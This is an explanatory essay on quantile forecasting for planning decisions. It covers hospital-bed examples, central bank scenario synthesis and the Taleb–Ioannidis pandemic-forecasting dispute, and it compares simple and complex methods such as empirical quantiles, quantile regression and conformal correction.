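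Adding high quantiles usually overstates the same quantile of the total when the quantities are independent and have thin tails. If a shop's weekly demand is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, its 0.9 quantile is about 76. Four of those add up to about 303, but the 0.9 quantile of total demand over four independent weeks is only about 251, because busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out. A shop that orders once every four weeks should therefore forecast the four-week total directly. The mean of a total, by contrast, is always the sum of the means.

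### Days that go wrong together

Separate daily quantiles also leave out whether bad days cluster. Suppose the hospital staffs to its 0.8 quantile on each of five days, so each day has a 20% chance of a shortage. The daily quantiles would be the same whether the shortages were independent or an outbreak could cause shortages on all five days.

| Days with a shortage | If days are independent | If all five go wrong together |
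|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 20% |
| Three or more | 6% | 20% |
| All five | 0.03% | 20% |

If the regular staff can cover two days of shortage with overtime but not three, the hospital needs the second row of the table to decide whether to book agency nurses for the week. The daily quantiles aren't enough to calculate that row. If the days are independent, there is a 41% chance that demand rises at least once above a line drawn through five daily 0.9 quantiles. That line is also easy to misread as a bad week that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded.

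For such decisions, a forecaster can simulate whole sequences of outcomes. A simple way is to copy complete weeks from past records, which keeps runs of bad days together. The planner then calculates what each plan would cost in each simulated week and chooses the one with the lowest average cost. The same method works for a battery that must last through a run of cold evenings, or for patients who occupy a bed for several days.

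Many decisions don't need this. If the hospital can change the number of beds every day, and a shortage on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday worse, the week's expected cost is the sum of the daily expected costs, however the days depend on each other. The best plan is then to set the number of beds each day to that day's cost-matched quantile.

### Scenarios at central banks

Economic policymakers need to know which variables are likely to worsen together, as well as when. In December 2018, Federal Reserve staff expected the US economy to grow by 2.4% in 2019, with inflation of 2.0%. They also described a "supply constraints" scenario with the same growth but inflation of 2.6%. Quantiles of growth could not distinguish the two, although a central bank might set very different interest rates for them.

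A scenario is a forecast made under stated assumptions, with an explanation of what causes what. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) argues that scenarios and predictive distributions have opposite weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's scenarios described how a financial crisis might cause a recession but not how likely one was. Its distributions gave the probability of weak growth without identifying a cause. A survey cited in the paper found that the share of central banks using scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025.

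Their method, Scenario Synthesis, connects the two:

1. Give each scenario a distribution. Federal Reserve staff had published only a single path for each one, so Adrian and colleagues moved the main forecast's distribution to centre on that path.
2. Choose a reference distribution, such as a survey of forecasters or a statistical model that estimates quantiles from financial conditions.
3. Find the weights that make the mixture, weight₀ × main forecast + weight₁ × scenario 1 + …, match the reference as closely as possible.

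They applied it to December 2007, the month in which a US recession began. The New York Fed's staff distribution implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink over 2008, whereas a survey of professional forecasters implied 7%. A "credit crunch" scenario received a weight of 0.24 when the staff distribution was the reference and 0.01 when the survey was. Even the best mixture scored only 69% against the staff distribution, where 100% is a perfect match. The harshest scenario had growth of −0.4%, which was too mild to represent the lower tail. For December 2018, the best match with the New York Fed's statistical distribution was 96%.

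Adrian and colleagues say that the weights are probabilities only if every distribution comes from the same model and the scenarios cover all possibilities without overlapping, so the credit crunch's weight of 0.24 is not a 24% probability. They also cap each scenario's weight at that of the main forecast. This cap helped determine the result in the 2007 exercise, where the main forecast, the credit crunch and two optimistic scenarios all received 0.238. The method is more convincing for finding gaps in a set of scenarios than for estimating how likely each one is.

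Considering growth and inflation together made the 2018 match worse, at 80%. It also raised the weight on a foreign slowdown from 0.17 to 0.38, because that scenario combined weak growth with low inflation. To build the joint distribution, Adrian and colleagues had to link the separate distributions of growth and inflation with a copula, a formula that adds an assumed dependence between them. Their copula assumed that extreme values had no special tendency to occur together. They call this approach second best and note that researchers know much more about the tails of single variables than about joint tails.

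### The 2020 dispute over pandemic forecasts

Simulated paths and scenarios both depend on someone having recorded or imagined a bad enough outcome. In June 2020, the International Institute of Forecasters published opposing essays on COVID-19 forecasting in *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis*. Both sides thought the forecasting had failed, but they disagreed about why.

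*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) attributes the failure to poor data and poor models. New York's governor had cited projections that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening, but 896 people died. The causes the paper lists include inflated early estimates of the fatality rate, models that assumed everyone was equally likely to infect everyone else, undisclosed methods, and a tendency to publicise extreme forecasts. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend better data, more realistic probabilistic models that forecasters keep updating, and attention to the harm that countermeasures do. They accept that governments may have to act on extreme forecasts early in an outbreak, but want them to drop implausible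 ones as evidence arrives.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that a single number is meaningless for a quantity like pandemic deaths, so better models would not have fixed the forecasts. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare extreme values dominate the mean or the total. The chance of exceeding a large value x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of past events does not converge as more events are added. Cirillo and Taleb had estimated that α was below 1 for deaths in 72 past epidemics. Taleb and colleagues concluded that governments should study the tail and stop outbreaks early, while that costs little, instead of waiting for more data.

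Their model of exponential growth shows how such a tail can arise. In it, an epidemic's size is e^r, where r, its total growth, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The chance that the size exceeds x is the chance that r exceeds ln x, which is x^(−0.5). So α is 0.5, and the mean size is infinite even though the mean of r is 2.

| Quantile level | Growth r | Size e^r |
|---|---|---|
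| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The two sides disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues also list exponential models' sensitivity to small errors as a cause of failure, and call it "inherently impossible to fix".

They disagree more sharply about the 72 epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues object that historians recorded the most notable outbreaks and missed countless small ones, possibly including thousands with more than 1,000 deaths. Taleb and colleagues reply that studying extremes requires selecting them, that the data cover only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random subsets of 30 give similar estimates of α. The first part of the reply is right, because outbreaks with two deaths don't affect the shape of the tail. The subsets are weaker evidence, because they are all drawn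 from the recorded epidemics and so omit the same unrecorded ones. If many epidemics just above 1,000 deaths are missing, the true tail is thinner than the estimate.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that a forecast can change behaviour and so prevent the outcome it describes. A missed forecast of deaths therefore doesn't prove that the model was bad. This weakens some of Ioannidis and colleagues' examples, but it can't explain the disagreement they found among eight models in early June. The models' forecasts of weekly US deaths about three weeks ahead ranged from 2,419 to 11,190. Their 95% intervals ran from fewer than 100 deaths to more than 16,000, so issuing ranges had not resolved the disagreement either.

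### Whether fat tails defeat quantiles too

Taleb and colleagues also reject replacing the single number with a distribution. They call distributional forecasts "often uninformative" under fat tails, because a distribution built from past outcomes omits the extremes that haven't happened yet, and those matter most.

The claim is correct about the size of the next extreme. With 20 past outcomes from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/21, whether or not the tail is fat. But if the tail follows x^(−α), an outcome that breaks the record has an even chance of being at least 2^(1/α) times as large as the old record. This factor, which a table of past quantiles does not show, is 1.26 for α = 3 and 4 for α = 0.5.

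Quantiles exist even when the mean doesn't, as the table of epidemic sizes shows, and some decisions require only a quantile. For example, the rule for adding one more bed doesn't depend on how large the largest outcome might be. It works even if the average cost of shortages is infinite, as long as each missing bed costs the same. That assumption is hard to defend in a disaster, when hospitals fill up.

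The claim is also weaker over short horizons. If a forecaster's estimate of an epidemic's daily growth rate is wrong by 0.05, the forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.4 after a week (e^(0.05 × 7)) and about 20 after 60 days. A quantile forecast of next week's hospital admissions can therefore be useful during an epidemic whose final death toll nobody can forecast. For ordinary electricity demand or grocery sales, physical limits and steady habits usually keep extremes much closer to past values.

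The objection to quantiles holds when losses have no practical limit and someone has to bear all of them, as an insurer or a government might in a pandemic. Expected shortfall doesn't solve this, because it is infinite at every level if α is 1 or less. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true average is finite, but any estimate of it depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes about catastrophes larger than any on record. This is the strongest argument for Taleb and colleagues' preference for precaution over forecasts.

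Their own example of good practice, however, is close to a quantile forecast. The Netherlands designs its dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any yet observed. Engineers estimate these levels with extreme value theory, a set of methods for extending the tail of a distribution beyond the data. A dyke height that the sea has a stated small probability of exceeding is a high quantile. The argument is therefore only against reading such quantiles directly from past records.

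Extending the tail requires an estimate of α, which Taleb and colleagues say can be obtained from data fairly quickly. But even a modest error in α can change a high quantile substantially. In the epidemic model, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the 0.99 quantile from 10,000 to about 720.

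## What counts as a simple quantile model and how to build one

The ward's quantiles came from sorting the values from 20 past weeks and counting up the list. This method is simple in three ways. It has no estimated parameters, which are numbers fitted to data. It needs few past values, at least for a quantile such as 0.8. And a planner can do every step by hand. People call a method simple for any one of these reasons, but many methods have only one of these properties.

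In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) use only the last of the three. They call forecasting simple if its users understand the method, how it represents prior knowledge, how its parts fit together, and how the forecasts relate to the decision. The test is to ask the users to explain it. The number of variables doesn't matter, so a hospital forecast that adds up separate forecasts for 12 kinds of patient could be simple. The test is still hard to pass. Green and Armstrong describe a large firm that paid an outside vendor a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. The vendor ran courses on the model, but none of the analysts interviewed by Armstrong and his fellow consultants could explain how it worked.

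| Method | Estimated parameters | Data the user needs | Can most users explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 quantile of past values | None | A few dozen values | Yes |
| 0.99 quantile of past values | None | At least 100 values, preferably many more | Yes |
| GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility | Three | Hundreds of values or more | No |
| Pretrained time-series model | Usually millions | The recent history of one series | No |

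With fewer than 100 values, the counting rule gives the highest recorded value as the 0.99 quantile. A pretrained model can need less local data than any other method in the table, but it is the hardest to explain. Five common methods are close to simple in all three senses.

### Quantiles of past values

In the first method, which the ward used, the planner sorts past values from conditions similar to those expected next. For level τ and n values, the planner then takes the value at position τ × n, rounded up.

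The method assumes that the next value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of past ones. A trend or a regular pattern, such as busy Mondays, breaks this assumption. Suppose a ward needs 20 to 29 beds on Mondays and 10 to 19 on other days, with every number in each range equally likely. The 0.9 quantile over all days is 22 beds, which gives exactly 90% coverage, but the ward runs short on 70% of Mondays and on no other day. If the planner sorts Mondays separately, the 0.9 quantile is 28 beds for Mondays and 18 for the rest of the week.

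Splitting the records by weekday leaves fewer days for estimating each quantile, and high quantiles from short records tend to be too low. Twenty weeks contain 140 days but only 20 Mondays. If the next Monday is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 past ones, it will be at or below the eighteenth lowest, their 90% quantile, with probability 18/21, or 86%. With 140 comparable days, the probability is 126/141, or 89%. A planner who splits further, into Mondays in flu season, will have more relevant records but even fewer of them.

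This simple method can be hard to beat. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026) describes distributions of past case counts as a consistently competitive benchmark for forecasting West Nile virus. The forecaster Stephan Kolassa has also tested empirical quantiles on retail sales.

### A point forecast plus its past errors

Many organisations already have a point forecast that allows for trends and seasons. They can turn it into quantiles by looking at how wrong it has been:

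1. For each past period, subtract the forecast from the outcome.
2. Sort these errors.
3. Add the τ quantile of the errors to the new point forecast.

Suppose a hospital forecasts 100 admissions next week, and its last ten errors, in order of size, were −12, −8, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 19. The ninth is 10, so the 0.9 quantile is 110 admissions. The median is 99 and the 0.1 quantile is 88. (Ten errors are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to rely on. The next error has only a 9/11 chance, or 82%, of being at or below the ninth.)

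The method corrects a constant bias automatically. If the hospital's forecasts had all been 5 lower, including the new one, every error would have been 5 higher and the 0.9 quantile would still be 110. More generally, Lee and Scholtes (2013) prove in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that, as the record grows, the intervals reach the right coverage on average for any point forecast that uses a fixed number of recent observations, even one that includes human judgement. A bad forecast only makes the intervals wider. The proof requires a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, so forecasters may first have to remove trends and seasonal patterns. In their tests, the method was fairly reliable up to ten periods ahead with more than 120 observations.

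The usual alternative is to calculate quantiles from the errors' standard deviation, assuming the errors are normally distributed. Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Tales from tails*, argue that real forecast errors are usually neither normal nor symmetric. Their illustration supports this only weakly, because it uses absolute errors, which can't be negative and so are almost certain to be skewed. But they also cite an inventory control study in which the error distributions were far from normal.

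A bigger weakness Lee and Scholtes identify is that the spread doesn't depend on current circumstances. The hospital would add the same 10 admissions to its forecast in a quiet August and during a flu outbreak.

### What happens when volatility doubles

Now suppose admissions become twice as volatile, so typical errors are −24, −16, −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 12, 20 and 38. The 0.9 quantile should rise to 120, but the hospital would still calculate 110 because its records contain only the old errors. Three of the ten new errors are above 10, so admissions would exceed 110 about three times in ten rather than one.

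The quantile adjusts slowly as new errors are added to the record. With a long record of normally distributed errors, outcomes would still exceed the 0.9 quantile about 17% of the time, rather than 10%, even when half of the record came from after the change. A shorter record would adapt faster but leave fewer errors for estimating a high quantile.

Banks encounter this problem with historical simulation, finance's name for the same idea. A bank applies each of the last 250 days' market movements to its current investments, sorts the resulting gains and losses, and takes the third-largest loss as the 0.99 quantile. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, applied this method to a portfolio of US shares around the crash of 19 October 1987. The estimate barely moved the next day, because the crash became the largest loss and pushed the previous second-largest into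 third place, where it replaced a loss of almost the same size. Losses exceeded the estimated 0.95 quantile on seven of that October's 21 trading days, whereas they would have exceeded a correct forecast on about one.

Giving recent days more weight helps some investors but not others. The latest day had more than 1% of the weight, so the 0.99 quantile for the share portfolio jumped to the size of the crash. Pritsker then looked at an investor who had bet on a fall in prices. This investor gained hugely from the crash, so the estimated risk didn't rise, even though a sharp rebound had become more likely. The estimate rose only after the market partly recovered and the investor lost money.

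A better remedy is to rescale the old errors, a method called filtered historical simulation:

quantile = point forecast + current volatility × τ quantile of (past error / volatility at the time).

The hospital's ten original errors have a standard deviation of about 9. If volatility is now 18, the ninth error becomes 10/9 × 18 = 20, and the 0.9 quantile is 120, as it should be. The hospital has to estimate current volatility, though, and financial analysts usually do so with GARCH:

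next variance = ω + γ × (latest error)² + β × (latest variance).

The variance is the square of the volatility. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (Gerlach, Naimoli and Storti, 2025) includes a simulation with γ = 0.10 and β = 0.89, so a large error of either sign raised the next variance, and the effect faded over many days.

Gerlach and colleagues also tried scaling by an estimated quantile instead of the standard deviation. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the standard deviation worked better when errors were normally distributed, and the quantile worked better when tails were very fat. In the fat-tailed cases, scaling by a quantile between 0.85 and 0.95 generally gave the best forecasts of extreme losses. Quantiles in that range can be estimated more precisely than the 0.99 quantile. Both methods improve on unscaled errors when volatility changes,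 but few ward managers could explain either method.

### The last value plus past changes

Epidemic forecasters often use a method that doesn't need a separate point forecast. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected research groups' forecasts during the pandemic, needed a neutral model against which to compare them. According to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the Hub's baseline took the most recent week's deaths as its median and based the spread on past weekly changes. The steps are:

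1. List every past change from one week to the next.
2. Add the same changes with their signs reversed, so that rises and falls are equally likely.
3. Draw a change at random and add it to the latest value. For a forecast several weeks ahead, draw one change for each week and add them all.
4. Repeat this many times, replace any negative results with zero, and read off the quantiles.

Suppose a hospital's last six weekly admission counts were 40, 44, 42, 50, 49 and 60. The changes are 4, −2, 8, −1 and 11, and including each one with its sign reversed gives ten changes. Adding these to the latest count, 60, gives a median of 60 for next week and interpolated 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of about 52 and 68.

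The baseline does not account for the recent rise in admissions. If admissions grew by 20% a week for four weeks, they would reach 124. The baseline's four-week median would still be 60, and even drawing the largest change four times would give only 104. The baseline therefore performs worst at the start of a wave, when hospitals most need a warning. Even so, many pandemic models failed to beat it overall.

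Forecasters can modify this model. *quantile baseline*, a guide to software for it, includes versions that leave out the reversed changes, which keeps any trend, and versions that use only the latest 28 days. CMU Delphi's *Introducing the flatline forecaster* describes a similar model that also repeats the latest value but takes its intervals from the past errors of that forecast at the chosen horizon. This is the previous method with "no change" as the point forecast.

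### Linear quantile regression

Quantile regression lets the spread depend on circumstances. The analyst chooses an input x, such as last week's flu cases or an existing point forecast, and fits a line for each quantile level by minimising the pinball loss:

τ quantile = a + b × x.

Suppose an analyst uses a point forecast, x, as the input to a quantile model and estimates the 0.1 quantile as 0.8x and the 0.9 quantile as 1 + 1.3x. For a forecast of 10 beds, the 80% interval runs from 8 to 14. For a forecast of 30, it runs from 24 to 40. Adding past errors to the point forecast would have given intervals of the same width in both cases. An early paper on the method, *Quantile regression approach to generating prediction intervals*, instead let the quantiles of the errors depend on how far ahead the forecast was.

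Quantile regression assumes that each quantile follows a straight line and that the line will not change. Lines fitted separately for different quantiles can cross. High quantiles need a lot of data, because only about a tenth of past outcomes lie above a fitted 0.9 quantile.

Bruzda (2016), in *Quantile Forecasting in Operational Planning and Inventory Management*, tested 26 procedures on 30 short series, including supermarket cheese sales and water demand. Linear quantile regression was sometimes the best method for an individual series, but at the 0.9 and 0.95 levels its average loss was clearly higher than that of adding a margin to an ordinary point forecast. This is probably because the series were short. With 64 observations, only about three outcomes lie above the 0.95 quantile, yet the regressions could have up to eight coefficients. The normal formula was rarely the best for any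 one series at the 0.95 level, but it had the lowest average loss after Bruzda removed the most extreme results, and she calls it a "safe choice". The test was small, with four forecasts per series, or 120 at each level, so only six outcomes would have been above a correct 0.95 quantile.

An analyst who has several point forecasts can use them all as inputs, a method called quantile regression averaging:

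τ quantile = a + b₁ × forecast 1 + b₂ × forecast 2 + …

Each quantile level has its own weights, so a forecast that predicts high demand well can count for more at the 0.9 level than at the median. Electricity forecasters use the method widely. If two of the forecasts are nearly identical, however, the data can't determine how to divide the weight between them, and the coefficients can change greatly from one fit to the next. The method also has many parameters for a simple model. Three point forecasts require four coefficients at each level, or 396 for the 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99.

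### A conformal correction

Any of these methods can produce quantiles that are consistently too low or too high. A conformal correction uses data that played no part in building the forecast to move them:

1. Fit the quantile forecast on one part of the records and hold back the rest.
2. For each of the n held-back periods, subtract the forecast quantile from the outcome.
3. Sort these differences and take the one at position τ × (n + 1), rounded up.
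4. Add it to future forecasts of that quantile.

Suppose a hospital holds back ten weeks of data, and demand minus the forecast 0.9 quantile was −11, −9, −7, −6, −4, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 6 beds. Demand exceeded the quantile in three weeks instead of about one. The position of the correction in this ordered list is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the hospital should add the tenth difference, 6 beds, to its forecast. If the largest difference had been −4, it would subtract 4. Using n + 1 instead of the ordinary counting rule's n allows for the short record.

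The next outcome then has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the corrected quantile, however bad the original forecast was. This guarantee requires that the held-back weeks and the next one were equally likely to come in any order, which is false if demand is growing. The guarantee also holds only on average across all weeks. If one week in six is a flu week, coverage of 97% in ordinary weeks and 55% in flu weeks would satisfy it.

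*A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (Cao, 2024) addresses the second problem by correcting each forecast with errors from similar circumstances, such as other flu weeks. The planner again has to choose between a few closely matching records and many loosely matching ones.

If conditions change, a hospital can instead adjust the quantile after every outcome. For a 0.9 quantile, it might raise the quantile by 1.8 admissions after an outcome above it and lower it by 0.2 after any other outcome. The adjustments cancel out when outcomes exceed the quantile one time in ten. In the example of doubled volatility, if three outcomes in ten weeks exceeded the quantile, it would rise from 110 to 114, well short of 120. Larger adjustments would reach 120 sooner but make the quantile fluctuate more in calm periods.

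### Which past errors to use

A forecaster can use either fitting errors, which are the gaps between a model and the data used to fit it, or genuine forecast errors, which come from predicting outcomes that were not in that data. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, argued that applied work should be most concerned with genuine errors. These tend to be larger, because fitting adjusts a model to noise in the data. The traditional advice is therefore to use genuine errors, and Lee and Scholtes follow it.

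In August 2026, Zaborowski and colleagues published a comparison that mostly favoured fitting errors. They used 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, on subjects such as industry, finance and population. They cut each series to its latest 324 months and kept the last 12 for testing. They forecast those 12 months one to 12 months ahead with three standard models: Theta and exponential smoothing, which both give recent months more weight, and ARIMA, which predicts a value from earlier values and errors.

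They then turned the point forecasts into quantiles with four methods, using each method once with fitting errors and once with genuine one-month-ahead errors. The benchmark was the normal distribution that widely used forecasting software supplies with each model. The table shows how much each method reduced the average pinball loss over 99 quantile levels, relative to that benchmark.

| Method | Theta, fitting | Theta, genuine | Smoothing, fitting | Smoothing, genuine | ARIMA, fitting | ARIMA, genuine |
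|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of past errors | 3.10% | 2.58% | 3.25% | 1.76% | 3.52% | 3.15% |
| Conformal, with symmetric intervals | 2.56% | 2.33% | 3.14% | 1.79% | 3.67% | 3.37% |
| Quantile regression | 4.59% | 3.48% | 0.52% | 2.30% | 4.53% | 3.91% |
| GARCH | 2.08% | 1.15% | 0.21% | 0.02% | 2.67% | 1.78% |

Fitting errors did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and every version beat the benchmark on average. Quantile regression had the largest gains for two models but almost none for exponential smoothing when it used fitting errors. Quantiles of past fitting errors gained 3.1% to 3.5% for all three models, so they are the safer choice for someone who doesn't want to test several methods.

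These results don't show that raw fitting errors are good enough. Zaborowski and colleagues first rescaled them, multiplying each quantile's distance from the median by

the model's estimate of its forecast error at that horizon / the standard deviation of its fitting errors.

This step corrects for fitting errors being too small and for uncertainty growing with the forecast horizon. The distribution therefore takes its shape from the fitting errors and its width from the model's formula.

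The comparison may also have put genuine errors at a disadvantage. Zaborowski and colleagues acknowledge that each series had 72 fewer genuine errors than fitting errors, because the models needed 72 months of data before making their first forecast. The earliest genuine errors came from models fitted to those few months, and may be a poor guide to the errors of a model fitted to 312. For longer horizons, Zaborowski and colleagues scaled up one-month-ahead errors with the model's formula, whereas Lee and Scholtes would collect errors at each horizon. So although fitting errors had a larger advantage at longer horizons, this is not evidence against Lee and Scholtes's method. The score also averages 99 quantile levels, so it is weak evidence about the 0.99 quantile alone.

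Fitting errors take much less computing time to obtain. With ARIMA, recreating the past forecasts for one series took 3.3 minutes, while fitting the model once took 1.1 seconds. For 10,000 products, that is about 23 days of computing compared with three hours. An organisation that has kept its old forecasts doesn't need to recreate them, because it already has the genuine errors.

The finding applies to models with few parameters and long monthly records. A large neural network can come close to memorising its training data. Its fitting errors are then nearly zero, and rescaling them can't recover the true shape of the error distribution. Someone using such a model needs errors from data it has not seen.

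### What complex models add

Boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained time-series models are at the complex end of the range. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is Monday or whether there were more than 20 flu cases last week, and gives a forecast for each combination of answers. Boosting adds hundreds of small trees together, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer. Boosted trees and neural networks can minimise the same pinball loss as linear quantile regression, but the quantile doesn't have to follow a straight line.

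This flexibility lets them use many inputs and find interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose Mondays add three beds to a ward's demand and a flu outbreak adds four, but a Monday during an outbreak adds 12. A linear model with one term for each would add seven. An analyst who suspects the interaction can include a term for it, but 30 inputs have 435 possible pairs, and a boosted-tree model can search for the ones that matter without the analyst specifying them.

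Complex models can also learn across series. A new ward with three weeks of records has too little data to estimate its own 0.9 quantile, but a model trained on hundreds of wards can use the typical pattern of the first months after opening. Planners can similarly pool errors from similar wards, but they have to choose those wards themselves. Pretrained time-series models go further by learning from large collections of series across many fields, so a user can enter the recent history of a new series and get quantiles without fitting anything.

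A complex model may still need a simple correction. Cao tested linear quantile regression, two kinds of boosted trees and a neural network on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, with inputs such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. Correcting the forecasts with errors from similar conditions outperformed the benchmark methods throughout and reduced the loss by up to 47%, though the typical reduction was smaller. The tests used quantile levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where there is far more data for the correction than at 0.99.

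## The argument for simple quantile models, premise by premise

Complex models can find patterns that simple ones miss, so the case for a simple quantile model has to be that those patterns often don't help with a decision about risk. The argument has five premises:

1. High quantiles depend on few observations, so a flexible model is likely to fit noise.
2. Conditions change, and a model fitted closely to the past then fails.
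3. A more accurate forecast often leads to the same action.
4. People who rely on a model need to be able to understand, challenge and repair it.
5. People can run a fast model often enough to explore rare outcomes and uncertain parameters.

If the premises about noise and change are right, a simple model may be more accurate. The other three premises could justify using a simple model even if it is less accurate.

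### Why high quantiles are hard to estimate

Suppose a forecaster sorts n independent past values and reads off the τ quantile. The standard error of the estimate, or the typical size of its error, is roughly

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q),

where q is the true quantile and f(q) is the density there, a measure of how closely values cluster around q. The top part is the typical sampling error in the share of values at or below q. Dividing by f(q) converts that error from a share into the units of the forecast. Where values are sparse, a small error in the share means a large error in the quantile.

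For 100 values from a standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives:

| Quantile level | Sampling error in the share | Density | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 points | 0.399 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 points | 0.175 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 points | 0.103 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 point | 0.027 | 0.37 |

The share varies less at the 0.99 level than at the median, but the density falls by much more, so the standard error is almost three times as large. A forecaster would need about 890 values to estimate the 0.99 quantile as precisely as the median can be estimated from 100. Roy, Laprise and Gachon (2016), in *Sampling errors of quantile estimations from finite samples of data*, give climate scientists multipliers that convert the standard error of the mean into that of a quantile. In the table's example, the mean has a standard error of 0.1, so the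 multiplier for the 0.99 quantile is about 3.7.

Fat tails make the problem worse. For the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the standard error of the 0.99 quantile is 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for the normal distribution. The formula is only rough here, because on average just one of the 100 values lies above the quantile. Danielsson and Zhou (2015, *Why risk is so hard to measure*) conclude that financial risk forecasts from small samples are extremely uncertain. They also find more estimation error in expected shortfall than in value at risk, which is a drawback of regulators' switch from value at risk to expected shortfall.

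These errors don't cancel out. If a bank's estimate of a normal 0.99 quantile is 0.37 too low, losses exceed it 2.5% of the time, and if it is 0.37 too high, they exceed it 0.35% of the time. The average is 1.4%, which is above the intended 1%. *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* proposes acting on a confidence bound instead of the estimate. For example, a bank that wants at most a 5% chance of a loss above its reserve could set the reserve at a 98% upper confidence bound on the 0.97 quantile. The chance of a loss above the reserve is then at most the 2% chance that the bound is too low plus the 3% chance of a loss above the quantile.

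### Bias and variance

A flexible model can make this worse by fitting chance variation in the sample. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to 50 randomly chosen days, used them to predict the other days, and repeated this with 5,000 samples. As the curves became more flexible, they fitted the 50 days more closely, but their predictions for the other days improved at first and then got worse.

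Statisticians explain this by dividing a forecast's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same model to many samples, its bias is the gap between its average forecast and the truth, and its variance measures how much its forecasts change from sample to sample. Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Making a model more flexible usually reduces bias and increases variance. The decomposition into bias, variance and noise is exact for squared error but not for pinball loss, although the same trade-off applies.

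Suppose a ward's daily demand has a standard deviation of five beds, and the 0.9 quantile for Mondays is one bed higher than for the week as a whole. The planners could estimate the Monday quantile from Mondays alone, which has almost no bias, or from all days, which has a bias of one bed but seven times as much data. If demand is normal and independent from day to day, the squared errors of the two estimates are:

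| Records | Days used | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | Mondays | 0 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| 20 weeks | All | 1 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| 5 years | Mondays | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 years | All | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

With 20 weeks of records, the planners do better to ignore the day of the week, even if they know that Mondays are busier. Ignoring it would be a mistake if they had five years of records. It would also be a mistake with 20 weeks if the gap were three beds, because the squared bias would then be 9.

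### Other ways to reduce the error

The standard-error formula describes the simplest method, reading a quantile from a sorted list. It therefore does not show that this method is better than one that uses more information. More information can help in at least three ways.

Inputs such as flu cases can explain part of the variation. If they halve the spread of the remaining variation, they also halve the standard error of its quantiles, though the planners then have to estimate the effect of flu. Shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate toward a more stable one, can also help. With 20 weeks of records, giving the Monday estimate a quarter of the weight and the all-days estimate the rest would reduce the total error from 1.52 to 1.28. The planners can also learn from related series, since 50 similar wards would provide 1,000 Mondays in 20 weeks.

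A large number of parameters doesn't always mean high variance. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a better measure than the parameter count in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. Their measure, effective degrees of freedom, reflects how strongly a model's fitted values respond to the data. A regression with 1,000 inputs and a heavy penalty on large coefficients has about one effective degree of freedom, because it forecasts little more than the average, while a regression with 15 inputs and no penalty has 16. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) similarly finds that some models with very many parameters are effectively less complex than smaller ones.

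Guo and colleagues also show that low variance alone isn't enough. They forecast US stock-market returns from up to 12,000 features built from standard economic indicators. Without a penalty, the error was highest when the model had as many parameters as observations, then fell as they added more parameters. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent, and some take it as a reason to prefer very large models. But the error never fell below that of a simple historical average, apparently because the indicators contained no useful signal. The study concerns average returns, and indicators that can't predict the average might still predict the spread.

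### When conditions change

Google Flu Trends, a complex model that estimated the share of US doctor visits due to flu from Google searches, failed on new data. According to Stuff's *How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless scientific predictions* (2022), it drew on 50 million queries but missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google's engineers then made it more complex, and in 2011–13 it consistently overestimated doctor visits, sometimes by more than 50%. Researchers led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer got better results using only the previous week's visits. In a commentary on this work, Ben Taieb and Taylor note that complex machine-learning methods tend to overfit past data and perform poorly when situations change quickly.

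But the one-number rule's success is partly evidence for using recent data, not just for simplicity. The rule used last week's visits, so it picked up any change within a week. A complex model that took the same number as an input could have adapted too.

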